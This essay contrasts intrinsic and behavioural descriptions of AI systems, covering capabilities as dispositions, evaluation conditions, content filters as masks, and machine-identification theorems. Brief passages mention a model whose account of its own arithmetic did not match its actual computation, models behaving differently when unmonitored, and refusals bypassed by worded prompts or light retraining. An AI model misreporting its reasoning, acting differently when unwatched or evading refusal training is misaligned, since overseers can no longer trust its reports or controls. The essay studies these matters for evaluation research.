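# Intrinsic properties and behavioural profiles: two ways of describing an AI system

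## What it means to describe an AI system from inside or by its behaviour

A description of an AI system from inside covers the numbers stored in it, the patterns those numbers produce when it runs, and any stable abilities and tendencies it has. A behavioural description covers what the system does when particular users give it particular inputs, with particular tools available. Developers, safety researchers and regulators need both, because they test a system in a limited set of situations and then have to predict what it will do in others. They also confuse the two. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) complains that people use words such as capability, skill and propensity interchangeably, and that evaluators treat a test score as though it were the ability behind it.

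### Can it add?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Simple arithmetic shows why describing one is hard. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits ("44 + 22 =") and then the same problems in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). The models stayed the same across formats, but median accuracy fell from 87.4% in digits to 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

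Those problems mix two-digit and three-digit numbers, and half of them have three terms, so they are not a clean test of two-digit addition. An older result is cleaner. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did much better at sums when the prompt included a few solved ones. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives these accuracies for addition, in percent:

| Digits in each number | No solved examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
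|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 9.3 |

Newer models have closed this gap. Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model roughly a ninetieth the size of GPT-3, gets 98.3% of three-digit sums right with no examples and 98.6% with two, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). But newer models have other gaps. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) kept the arithmetic the same but replaced the familiar digits with those of 20 other scripts, such as Bengali or Thai. The accuracy of four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, fell by roughly 66 to 87 percent on average. Most of the time, these models could name the script and convert its numerals when that was the whole task. Adding a key to the prompt that matched each unfamiliar digit to a familiar one restored more of the lost accuracy than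 any other change of wording.

The sentence "GPT-3 can add two-digit numbers" could describe three different things. If it describes the stored numbers that make up the model, it is either true for both columns of the table or false for both, since the stored numbers are the same in both. The 100% in the right column is a good reason to call it true, because the solved examples do not contain the answer to the new sum. If the sentence describes the record of answers, it summarises only past sums and gives no basis for predicting the next answer. If it describes the model together with its prompt, it is true with solved examples but only about three-quarters true without them, and the ability to add has to be judged separately for each prompt. This ambiguity rarely matters with people because, as de Varda and colleagues remark, anyone who can solve "2 + 5" can also solve "two plus five".

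### The parts of a working system

The stored numbers are the model's *weights*. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed; a model with "32 billion parameters" has about 32 billion of them. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input. Both are inside the model, but activations change with the input. An internal property can therefore depend on the system's surroundings, and a researcher who reads activations is observing the system's response to an input.

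The *prompt* is all the text the model receives, which is often more than the user typed. It may include solved examples, and a typical two-example prompt in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) has the lines "15 + 85 = 100" and "65 + 12 = 77", then the unfinished "43 + 90 =". It may also include text that software adds without showing the user. In the addition tests of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the template that formats messages for the model Olmo-3 put the same notice before every sum, describing the model as a function-calling assistant that currently has no functions.

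Such wrapping can have a large effect. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports a comparison on six questions that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could answer with any number from 1 to 30. The model's average score for the answer 17 was 0.284 with ordinary chat formatting and 0.854 when the formatting also included an empty block of the kind that normally holds the model's reasoning. The weights, the questions and the opening words of the answer were identical. Six questions to one small model are thin evidence about models in general, but they show that an apparently blank part of a prompt can affect a model's scores.

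A model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a *sampling method* turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Other methods draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or to an adjusted version of them, so the same prompt may produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Careful studies state which method they used. For example, *Tokenization counts* (2024) lists the conditions of its addition tests as greedy decoding, a fixed system prompt, and one, two, four or eight solved examples.

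Many systems now run a model inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes current AI agents as large general-purpose models with scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use. A system with a calculator in its scaffold can add well even if its model adds badly. The *background conditions* of a test are everything the tester controls other than the model's weights: the prompt, sampling method, tools, time limit and token limit.

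### Terms and notation

An *intrinsic property* is a property a system has regardless of its surroundings. The values of the weights are the clearest example. A *relational description* describes a system by how it responds to, or affects, specified environments, users or observers. The most useful relational description for AI evaluation is the *behavioural profile*, a table or function that gives the probability of each behaviour in each context. The GPT-3 table above is a small part of one.

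Abilities and tendencies are harder to place, and most of the interesting claims about AI systems are about them. They are *dispositions*, properties defined by what a thing would do under stated conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, even if nothing ever strikes it. A *capability* is a disposition to succeed at a kind of task, and it varies with the task's demands. For addition, these might include the number of digits, the number of steps and the amount of carrying. A *propensity* is a disposition to choose a kind of behaviour, and it varies with incentives and cues in the context. A model might give forbidden advice more often when the user offers a moral justification, or when nothing in the prompt suggests that the conversation is monitored. Capability and propensity may not be the only kinds of disposition involved. The empty block moved Qwen3-4B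 towards 17 without making any answer harder or offering a reward for any, and Voudouris and colleagues allow that context may shape behaviour in other ways.

Voudouris and colleagues put capabilities and propensities into a single expression:

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

This is the probability of behaviour $v$ given context $\pi$ and system properties $\theta$. If $v$ is a correct sum, $\pi$ is "two-digit numbers, no solved examples" and $\theta$ belongs to GPT-3, the value is 0.769. Here $\pi$ stands for the features of the context that the researcher expects to make a difference, not the exact wording of a prompt, so many different sums share the same $\pi$. The expression therefore still makes sense under greedy decoding, where any one prompt should give the same answer every time, because the probability is then the share of sums with those features that the model gets right. Similarly,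 $\theta$ can stand for the full list of weights or, far more coarsely, for one number that represents arithmetic ability.

A description from inside keeps $\theta$ and leaves $\pi$ open. A behavioural profile keeps the whole curve of $p$ against $\pi$ for one system, and treats $\theta$ as little more than a name tag for that system. The usual test score keeps neither. It averages over contexts,

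$$S = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\, p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the share of test items with context $\pi$, a share that the test's designer picks. Applied to the GPT-3 table, an equal mix of two- to five-digit sums without solved examples gives a score of 28.9%. The same mix with examples gives 53.8%. Keep only the two- and three-digit sums, with examples, and the score is 90.2%. All three numbers are true of the same weights. Anyone who quotes one of them as "GPT-3's ability to add" has built the designer's choice of $w$, and of the prompt, into a statement that sounds as if it were about $\theta$ alone.

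### Three questions that run together

A claim that a model can add, or that it tends to deceive, raises three questions: what kind of property this is, what evidence supports the claim, and which object has the property. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The property described may be a plain intrinsic one, such as the number of weights. It may also be a disposition, or a relation that holds only in certain surroundings, such as being the most accurate model on a leaderboard; a system can lose that position without changing. The kind of property does not settle the kind of evidence, though people tend to assume that claims about a system's inside require looking inside and claims about its behaviour require tests. Engineers learn how strong a beam is by loading it. De Varda and colleagues used evidence from inside 13 models to study their behaviour. They located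 the units each model relied on for sums in digits, and found that models that used more of those units for sums in English words tended to do better on the word sums (a correlation of 0.75).

Evidence from inside a model can also conflict with evidence from its behaviour. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer and the explanation are both behaviour, but the explanation did not match the computation the researchers had traced. A tester who saw only the answer could not have told which method the model used. The internal evidence was also incomplete,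 since Anthropic reports that its tools capture only a fraction of the total computation even on short prompts.

A description also depends on what counts as the system. "The model" may mean the weights alone, or the weights with a system prompt, a sampling method and safety filters. It may also mean the whole product, with its search tools and fact-checkers, or the product in a running exchange with its users. Voudouris and colleagues insist that each of these is a different system with different dispositions. They point out that a fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, and that a tester who drops the box measures the glass and the box together. The choice of system also changes where the line between $\pi$ and $\theta$ falls. A system prompt is part of the context if the claim is about the weights, but part of the system if the claim is about the product. Ferrario (2025), in *A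 Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, instead counts two systems as the same when they perform the same technical function and meet the same standards of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. On that view, a credit-scoring system can remain the same system even if retraining changes all its weights.

### Who holds what

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people answering different questions from among the three. Voudouris and colleagues ask what kind of property is being described. They treat capabilities and propensities as stable dispositions of the system itself, and a test result as one manifestation of them in a narrow range of contexts.

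Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, is more concerned about what the evidence allows. He defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and he uses a label like "shutdown avoidance" only as a name for a cluster of outputs under a scoring rule. He does this because several incompatible accounts of a model's internals can fit the same outputs. The model may still have stable dispositions, but he does not infer them from the scores.

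In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, whether an AI system is safe depends on where and how people deploy it. The same persuasive email can be used in a marketing campaign or a fraud. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe defends the claim in the title.

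Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, exists only relative to a frame that an observer brings. Of the positions discussed here, theirs ties agency least to the system itself. The frame specifies where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what counts as a goal, and which changes of behaviour count as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. One of their examples is a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens. It fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", but nothing in the thermostat determines whether that goal is meaningful.

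## Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Describing a model by its dispositions combines the two kinds of description. A claim that a model can write malware, or tends to flatter its users, attributes a property to the model, as a description of its intrinsic properties does, but that property amounts to a pattern of responses to contexts, as in a behavioural profile. Philosophers have tried since the early twentieth century to explain how the property relates to the pattern of responses, and the difficulties they met also arise for language models.

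### Causes, degrees and comparisons

Voudouris and colleagues adopt three conditions that philosophers commonly place on dispositions. One is a causal basis, meaning that some properties of the system must combine with properties of the context to cause the behaviour. A glass breaks because of its material and the force of the blow, and a model likewise gets a sum right or wrong because of its weights, its architecture and the problem it receives. A record of past answers, however regular, is not yet a disposition, because it does not show what would change the answers. To find that out, a tester holds the system constant, varies one feature of the context and observes the effect on the behaviour, without needing to know how the network produces it.

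Dispositions must also come in degrees, and two systems must be comparable even if nobody has tested them in identical conditions. Fragility depends mainly on force, so a tester can rank two glasses by the force needed to break them. Arithmetic ability is harder to compare because problems can be difficult in several ways at once. One model might cope with long numbers but lose track after four steps, while another handles ten steps but only with short numbers. Voudouris and colleagues propose comparing whole response surfaces, or the points at which the probability of success drops below some critical level. This works if one model does better throughout. If the surfaces cross, which model is better at arithmetic depends on how much weight we give each kind of problem.

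Philosophers who define dispositions by proportions have the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the detailed situations in which something strikes it. A more fragile object would break in more of them. But there are infinitely many such situations, some much more far-fetched than others, and it is hard to see how to decide how much weight each should get. A benchmark designer settles this problem by choosing the weights $w(\pi)$ in the test score.

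Voudouris and colleagues regard capabilities and propensities as conceptually independent. Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. A tester would vary the user's moral justifications, the signs of monitoring, and how urgent or vulnerable the user seems. None of these changes makes the answer harder to write. They propose to record whether the system gives disallowed advice, which is a strange measure of honesty and shows how much the result depends on the choice of $v$. They expect capability curves to fall steadily as demands rise. Propensity curves may have other shapes, since incentives can encourage or discourage the behaviour and a system can be too honest for some tasks.

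Capabilities and propensities are distinct in theory, but a single wrong answer does not show which of them explains the failure. A model that answers "What is 23 + 34?" with a joke may be unable to add, or it may be doing something other than adding.

### Kevin and the vases

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin try to separate those two kinds of failure. They begin with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, and use it to work out three requirements for any account of what a model can do.

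Kevin has to be reliable, because he may judge one vase correctly by luck. The same is true of models. An imaginary program, UNIFORM, ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, yet it can do almost nothing. How much reliability is enough depends on the purpose. One occurrence of hate speech may be enough to worry a developer.

An account also has to separate competence from performance, a distinction Harding and Sharadin take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Kevin's competence is his internal ability, and his performance is how well he does on a given day, which may suffer if the room is dark or he is distracted. Solved examples likewise raised GPT-3's performance without changing its weights. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also raises models' scores, and changing the sampling method or how text is split into tokens sometimes does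 too. These cases suggest a definition that Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning practitioners already use: a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of background conditions.

They reject this definition because success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the fakes. Similarly, a model that receives the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57 has given the right sum without adding anything. BERT, an early language model from Google, also scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using shortcuts, such as counting the words the sentences shared. Its scores dropped on examples that researchers built to defeat the shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorised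 a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs for testing causal reasoning.

Using a shortcut does not in itself rule out an ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right verdict on every vase, he could detect forgeries. A shortcut counts against an ability only if it would give the wrong result in some possible case.

### "Trying" to add

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to consider only outputs that are best explained as directed at X. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, such outputs reliably succeed across the relevant queries. They call producing these outputs "trying", but do not claim that the model has intentions. McGeer and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, go further, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning can have abilities closer to an agent's habits and skills,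 whereas programs built on logical rules have only the kind of dispositions that objects have, like fragility. Harding and Sharadin's analysis does not depend on whether this is right.

Elementary probability shows what the extra condition does. Write $s$ for success, $t$ for trying, $\bar t$ for not trying and $B$ for the background conditions. Then

$$P(s \mid B) = P(t \mid B)\,P(s \mid t, B) + P(\bar t \mid B)\,P(s \mid \bar t, B).$$

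The left-hand side is ordinary accuracy. The last term is coincidental success, such as the 57 that came from following an instruction. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a capability depends on $P(s \mid t, B)$, which needs to be high under only one suitable $B$. How often the model tries, $P(t \mid B)$, is closer to a propensity.

The account now depends on recognising $t$. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test. The output should change when the tester changes the prompt in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. If the tester replaces 23 with 24 in the "output 57" prompt, the answer is still 57, so the model was not adding. In a variant, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to say 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will probably change the answer, so the model was not adding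 there either. The evaluator discards every output that fails the test and checks the success rate on the rest.

The test handles these cases, but it cannot show on its own that a model is adding. A model that misread the sign and multiplied would answer 782 for 23 and 34. It would give a different number for 24 and 34, and 782 again if the prompt were worded differently, so it would pass both parts. Harding and Sharadin's underlying definition excludes this model because multiplication explains its answers better, and they say evaluators need to make changes for which the rival explanations predict different answers. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 is one such change, since an adder still answers 57 while a multiplier's answer changes from 782 to 792. But the evaluator must first list what else the model might be doing, and the test cannot rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

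In other cases the test is too strict. Writing "44 + 22" as "forty-four plus twenty-two" leaves the sum unchanged, so a model that is adding should give the same answer. A model with the median scores that de Varda and colleagues found, 87.4% in digits and 36.4% in English words, changes its answer on at least 51% of the problems. Read strictly, the test would disqualify all of those answers as attempts at addition, including the ones that were right in digits. Harding and Sharadin avoid this by allowing only changes that could occur in deployment. If the model's users will only type digits, the word problems are excluded and the same answers count as attempts at addition again, so whether the model was "trying" depends partly on who will use it.

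A third difficulty comes from prompts that contain the answer. Suppose a tester's software works out each sum and puts the result in the prompt as a hint. Harding and Sharadin want to exclude this case, since the model only has to repeat the hint. Their test excludes it if the tester edits the finished prompt, changing 23 to 24 and leaving the old hint in place. But if the tester changes the numbers and then reruns the software, the hint will be correct every time, and the model will appear to be adding.

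Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test has other limits. It cannot separate two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. It is of limited use for a task like translation, where almost any change to the text matters. Behaviour alone may never settle which explanation is best, and they suggest that evaluators may then have to look inside the model.

The analysis also leads to testable claims. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt, among other effects, get a model to try the task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it is trying. GPT-3's addition scores give some reason to doubt the first claim. If solved examples affected only trying, and lucky correct answers were negligible, the ratio of the scores without and with examples at each length would equal the ratio of the rates of trying. Without examples,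 GPT-3 would then be trying 77% as often as with them on two-digit sums, 43% on three-digit sums, 16% on four-digit sums and less than 10% on five-digit sums. It is hard to see why a model would recognise a request for a short sum most of the time and almost never recognise the same request with longer numbers. More likely, the examples also helped GPT-3 to add. If so, the same change of prompt altered both factors in the equation, and we cannot tell from the two scores alone how much of the gain came from each.

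### Where the model ends

An evaluator who attributes an ability to "the model" has to say which parts of the system count as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function, which turns a list of tokens into a score for every possible next token. They treat everything else, including the sampling method and the software that splits text into tokens, as background conditions, because evaluators vary all of it in practice.

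Harding and Sharadin generalise this into a rule, which they call the fixed-point perspective. It makes sense, on this view, to treat anything evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of the model. For example, Olmo-3's template puts a notice about function-calling before every message. The notice would be part of the model if every evaluation of Olmo-3 included it, but would become background as soon as some evaluators removed it. When a scaffold chains many calls to a model together in a complex way, Harding and Sharadin prefer to speak of a new model. They acknowledge that the choice is largely a convention, and say that the best convention is the one most useful to evaluators.

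This fits badly with the idea that Kevin's competence is something in his head. Imagine a model that adds well when its sampling method nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and badly when the method is more random. As long as the sampling method counts as background, the model can add, because it adds well under at least one setting. If every evaluator then adopted the more random setting, the rule would make that setting part of the model, and "the model" would no longer be able to add, although nobody had changed its weights. The convention is harmless if evaluators say which boundary they used, but it causes trouble when one team reports another team's finding about a core function as a finding about a product.

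### Finks and masks

Harding and Sharadin's "if it tried, it would succeed" is one of a family of conditional analyses. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine all endorsed the simplest one, on which an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard counterexamples to this analysis.

In 1994 C. B. Martin described a device, now known as a *fink*, that changes an object's disposition just as the disposition is about to show. A live wire, for example, is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a device attached to the wire detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire dead before contact. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. An AI parallel would be a system that keeps training while people use it, with a safeguard that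 overwrites the relevant weights whenever someone asks about explosives. The system has the knowledge to answer until someone asks, but the safeguard then destroys that knowledge before the system can answer.

David Lewis repaired the analysis by adding that the object must keep the internal property responsible for its behaviour for long enough. A model with frozen weights meets this condition because prompts cannot alter the weights. Finks therefore matter mainly for products that update or replace their models during use.

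A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place, as when a padded box keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Lewis's repair does not handle this case, because the glass keeps its internal structure and still does not break. Content filters are a parallel in AI. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect filter that catches every harmful output before a user sees it. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs and lacks only the ability to produce them in that deployment.

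Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not simply when struck. Both sides of this dispute expect a filtered model to produce harmful text with the filter off and none with it on. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by stating the conditions in full, as in "produces working instructions in 40% of attempts with no filter" (an invented figure). A vaguer phrase such as "under normal conditions" can make a claim empty. Critics of such phrases point out that "it would break if struck, under suitable conditions" may come to mean only that it would break unless it didn't. "The model can do X if properly prompted" is also empty if the only sign of proper prompting is that the model did X.

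There are also *mimickers*, which produce the effect without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. The "output 57" prompt is a mimicker of addition. Harding and Sharadin's "best explained" clause resembles Lewis's reply that a fragile thing must break by a direct and standard process.

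Masks are hardest to deal with when they are inside the object. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers, and one result is that it refuses harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think that for most capabilities this training lowers $P(t \mid B)$ without changing $P(s \mid t, B)$, so the model can still produce hate speech but seldom tries to. Their evidence is that carefully worded prompts bypass the refusals and that a small amount of further training removes them.

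Harding and Sharadin then imagine that the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever make the model try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They suggest borrowing an amendment from the literature on human abilities. Under this amendment, the model has the ability only if some other action is available to it that would lead to hate speech if tried. An action is available if the model has a reasonable probability of doing it. A perfectly trained model has no such action, so it lacks the ability.

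This verdict conflicts with their claim that if a model learns a task with very little extra training, that is indirect evidence that the original model could already do it. A model might refuse every prompt but comply after an hour of retraining. On the amended analysis, it lacked the ability before the retraining, but the ease of the retraining suggests that it had the ability all along. In a similar debate in metaphysics, Choi argues that an object was never fragile if something in its own nature would remove its fragility whenever a blow came, but several critics disagree. For practical purposes, a developer can decide according to the access outsiders have. If they can only send prompts, the amended verdict describes the risk they pose, but if they can obtain the weights, the developer should plan as though the model had the ability.

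### Keys, sockets and code reviews

Voudouris and colleagues define dispositions as intrinsic features of a system. They also cite a 2003 paper by the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, who argues that some dispositions are extrinsic. One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If the owner changes the lock, the key loses this power even though the key itself hasn't changed. A perfect copy of the key, in a town where the door has a different lock, never had the power.

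"Able to pass this company's code review" depends partly on the company's rules, although it looks like the same kind of property. Suppose a model writes code that the company's reviewers accept, and the company then bans a software library that the model uses constantly. The model starts to fail reviews even though its weights haven't changed. If the company lifts the ban, the model can pass again.

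In *Capabilities* (2024), Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, who design classification schemes for scientific and government data, propose a test for dispositions. If a thing can gain or lose a property without physically changing, the property is not a disposition. Steel cannot lose its ability to cut softer metals unless the steel changes, so this ability is a disposition. An assistant professor can gain tenure when someone signs a document, with no change in her body, so tenure is what they call a *role*. A model can gain or lose the ability to pass the company's review without changing, so the test would class that ability as a role too.

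But the comparison is poor, because the professor's tenure takes only a signature, whereas the model's code has to satisfy the reviewers. Damage to the weights would also end the model's ability, just as a new rule would. It is more useful to divide the claim in two. The model is disposed to write code with certain features, and the company currently accepts code with those features. The first part is a disposition on anyone's account, and the second is a fact about the company. The claim about the key divides in the same way, into the key's power to open locks of a certain shape and the fact that this door has such a lock.

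Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, would not accept this division as a general solution. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it never belongs to an agent alone, only to an agent together with its context. Their example is a battery, a wire and a socket that together will light any bulb screwed into the socket. They find that none of the six smaller combinations of these parts has that disposition, so it belongs to the whole. They also argue that an agent's performance generally will not carry over to a different context. They conclude that intelligence is tied to context and to particular tasks, and that no common scale can rank agents by it. If they are right, the comparisons that Voudouris and colleagues require cannot be made, at least between agents taken by themselves.

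The circuit example depends on Barack and Jaegle's choice to treat the wire as part of the system and the bulb as an external trigger. A battery manufacturer would instead test different batteries with the same wire, socket and bulb, and say that one battery can light the bulb and another cannot. Both descriptions are correct. The argument shows that "can light a bulb" is an incomplete description of a battery, just as "can answer questions" is an incomplete description of a core function that returns only scores, but it does not show that the battery lacks its own disposition to light bulbs *when connected in this way*.

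### Intrinsic, but specified by context

A harder objection to Voudouris and colleagues applies even where there is no lock or company to change. On their account, a researcher chooses the behaviour $v$, the features of context $\pi$ and the boundary of the system. They say that dispositions are "defined relative to whichever components" of the context drive the behaviour. This raises the question of how a property that cannot be stated without mentioning the system's surroundings could belong to the system regardless of them.

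The best reply is an analogy with electric charge. Physicists describe an electron's charge by the force it would experience at a given distance from another charge. That force varies with the distance and the other charge, but the electron's own charge stays the same, and the electron would have it even if it were alone. An object can therefore have a property on its own even when we must mention other things to describe it. We can check this for a model by copying its weights exactly and running the copy somewhere else. Given the same inputs and background conditions, the copy will produce each response with the same probability. The whole function from contexts to response probabilities is therefore intrinsic to the model, while its current context and its success rate in that context are not.

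The same reasoning applies to the code review. Let $\pi$ include the company's rules. Every copy of the model has the same function from possible sets of rules to the probability of passing. "Able to pass this company's review" refers to the value of that function for whatever rules the company has today. The claim is extrinsic because it identifies the rules by reference to the company.

The reply works without qualification only if $\pi$ specifies everything that affects the output. Usually it does not. "Two-digit sums with no solved examples" covers thousands of different prompts, and the probability for that description is an average over them:

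$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta) = \sum_x q(x \mid \pi)\, p(v \mid x, \theta).$$

Here $x$ is an exact prompt with all its background conditions, $\theta$ is the full list of weights, and $q(x \mid \pi)$ is how often the tester uses $x$ among the prompts that fit the description $\pi$. The weights fix every $p(v \mid x, \theta)$, but the tester chooses $q$, so two laboratories could test identical copies of a model on two-digit sums and report different probabilities because one used more sums that need carrying. If both use the same $q$, their figures should match, apart from sampling error.

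## What a complete record of behaviour would determine

A model's weights determine its behavioural profile, but it is less obvious whether the profile determines what is inside the model. The question is clearest in an ideal case, where a tester can run every possible test in every context and without sampling error. If those tests don't reveal some internal property, no behavioural evaluation will.

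### Sealed machines

The mathematician Edward Moore studied this case in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His experimenter feeds symbols into a sealed machine and watches its display. The machine has a fixed number of internal states. Each symbol either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one, and the display depends only on the current state.

A parity checker, for example, reads 0s and 1s and displays whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It needs two states to do this. An engineer could build another machine that counts the 1s in a cycle of four but displays only whether the count is even or odd. A 0 changes nothing in either machine.

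| 1s so far | State of the parity checker | State of the four-state counter | Display on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E | 0 | even |
| 1 | O | 1 | odd |
| 2 | E | 2 | even |
| 3 | O | 3 | odd |
| 4 | E | 0 | even |

No input makes the displays differ. The counter, unlike the checker, tracks whether the number of 1s is a multiple of four, but its display never shows this.

The full record still determines a good deal. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s how to build a machine from the record alone. Let $f(u)$ be the display after the input string $u$. Treat two strings $u$ and $v$ as equivalent if no continuation $w$ ever separates them:

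$$u \sim v \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f(uw) = f(vw)\ \text{ for every string } w.$$

For parity, "1" and "111" are equivalent, but "1" and "11" are not, because their displays differ even without a continuation. Every string falls into one of two groups, and these groups are the states of the smallest machine with this behaviour. A machine with this behaviour needs at least one state per group, because two strings that leave it in the same state lead to the same display after every continuation. Any other two-state machine with this behaviour is the same machine with its states renamed. Merging the counter's state 0 with 2, and 1 with 3, turns it into the parity checker.

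A complete record of behaviour determines the smallest machine that could have produced it, but not whether the actual machine is that one or a larger one.

Whether a record is complete also depends on what the display shows. If the engineer adds a light to the counter that comes on only in state 0, four 1s are enough to tell it from a parity checker with a light for "even". *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) makes this point about two machines that the computer scientist Robin Milner used as an example. Milner's experimenter cannot tell them apart, but only because their difference is hidden and they output only yes or no. Similarly, a language model service that returns only the text of an answer hides differences between models that would show up if it also returned the probability of each token.

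### How many tests are enough

A real tester has to stop at some point, and a machine that displays the right parity on every string of up to 999 inputs might still go wrong at the thousandth. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other experiment.

The situation improves if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most $n$ states each differ in behaviour at all, they differ on some string of at most

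$$2n - 2$$

inputs. (Moore's own figure is $2n-1$, because he counts readings of the display, including the one before the first input.) To see why, put the states of both machines together, $2n$ at most, and sort them into groups by what they display. Then split any group whose members move into different groups after the same input, and repeat. Each round brings out differences that lie one input further ahead, and once a round splits nothing, no later round will. The sorting starts with at least two groups and cannot end with more than $2n$, so it takes at most $2n-2$ rounds.

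The same reasoning works for machines of unequal size, with the total number of states in place of $2n$. A machine with fewer than 1,000 states that passes every parity test of up to 999 inputs is therefore a true parity checker. A larger machine could pass all of these tests and still give a wrong answer on a longer input.

The number of tests required grows quickly with the limit on states. With two input symbols and a limit of ten states, the tester needs every string of up to 18 inputs, which is 524,287 strings. With a limit of 100 states, the number is about $8 \times 10^{59}$. A language model with a limited context is also a machine with finitely many states, since the text in its context can serve as its state. GPT-3 takes at most 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which gives about $10^{9628}$ possible full contexts, so the bound on the number of tests is too large to be of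 practical use. Evaluators instead have to assume that untested contexts resemble tested ones. Theorems about limited sets of environments make this assumption more precise.

Moore also found a difficulty for testers who have only one machine and cannot reset it. In some machines, an experimenter can tell any two starting states apart with the right experiment, but no single experiment reveals which state the machine started in. Each input can change the machine's state, so an input that helps distinguish one pair of starting states can destroy the evidence needed to distinguish another pair. Evaluators of language models mostly avoid this problem by opening a new conversation, but they cannot do so with an agent that keeps a memory between tasks unless they can save and restore that memory.

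### Knowing an object by its relations

A theorem from another part of mathematics seems to give a stronger result. A *category* is a collection of objects with arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end combine into a single arrow, and every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. According to the Yoneda lemma, which Nobuo Yoneda discovered in 1954, the arrows into an object from all the objects of its category, together with the way those arrows combine, determine the object up to isomorphism. Two objects are isomorphic when there are arrows between them in both directions, and following one and then the other, in either order, changes nothing.

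In the whole numbers, for example, let there be an arrow from $a$ to $b$ whenever $a$ divides $b$. The arrows into 12 then come from 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and no other number has exactly this list of divisors. Suppose some number $m$ has the same list. Every number divides itself, so 12 and $m$ are both on this shared list. Therefore 12 divides $m$ and $m$ divides 12, so they are equal.

A tester who can try only some divisors may not be able to identify the number. For example, 1, 2 and 3 all divide both 6 and 12, so a tester limited to those probes cannot tell the two numbers apart. Adding 4 as a probe distinguishes them, because 4 divides 12 but not 6. If the tester knows the number is no larger than 12, the probes 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 are enough to identify it. Without a limit, no finite set of probes is enough, just as with Moore's machines.

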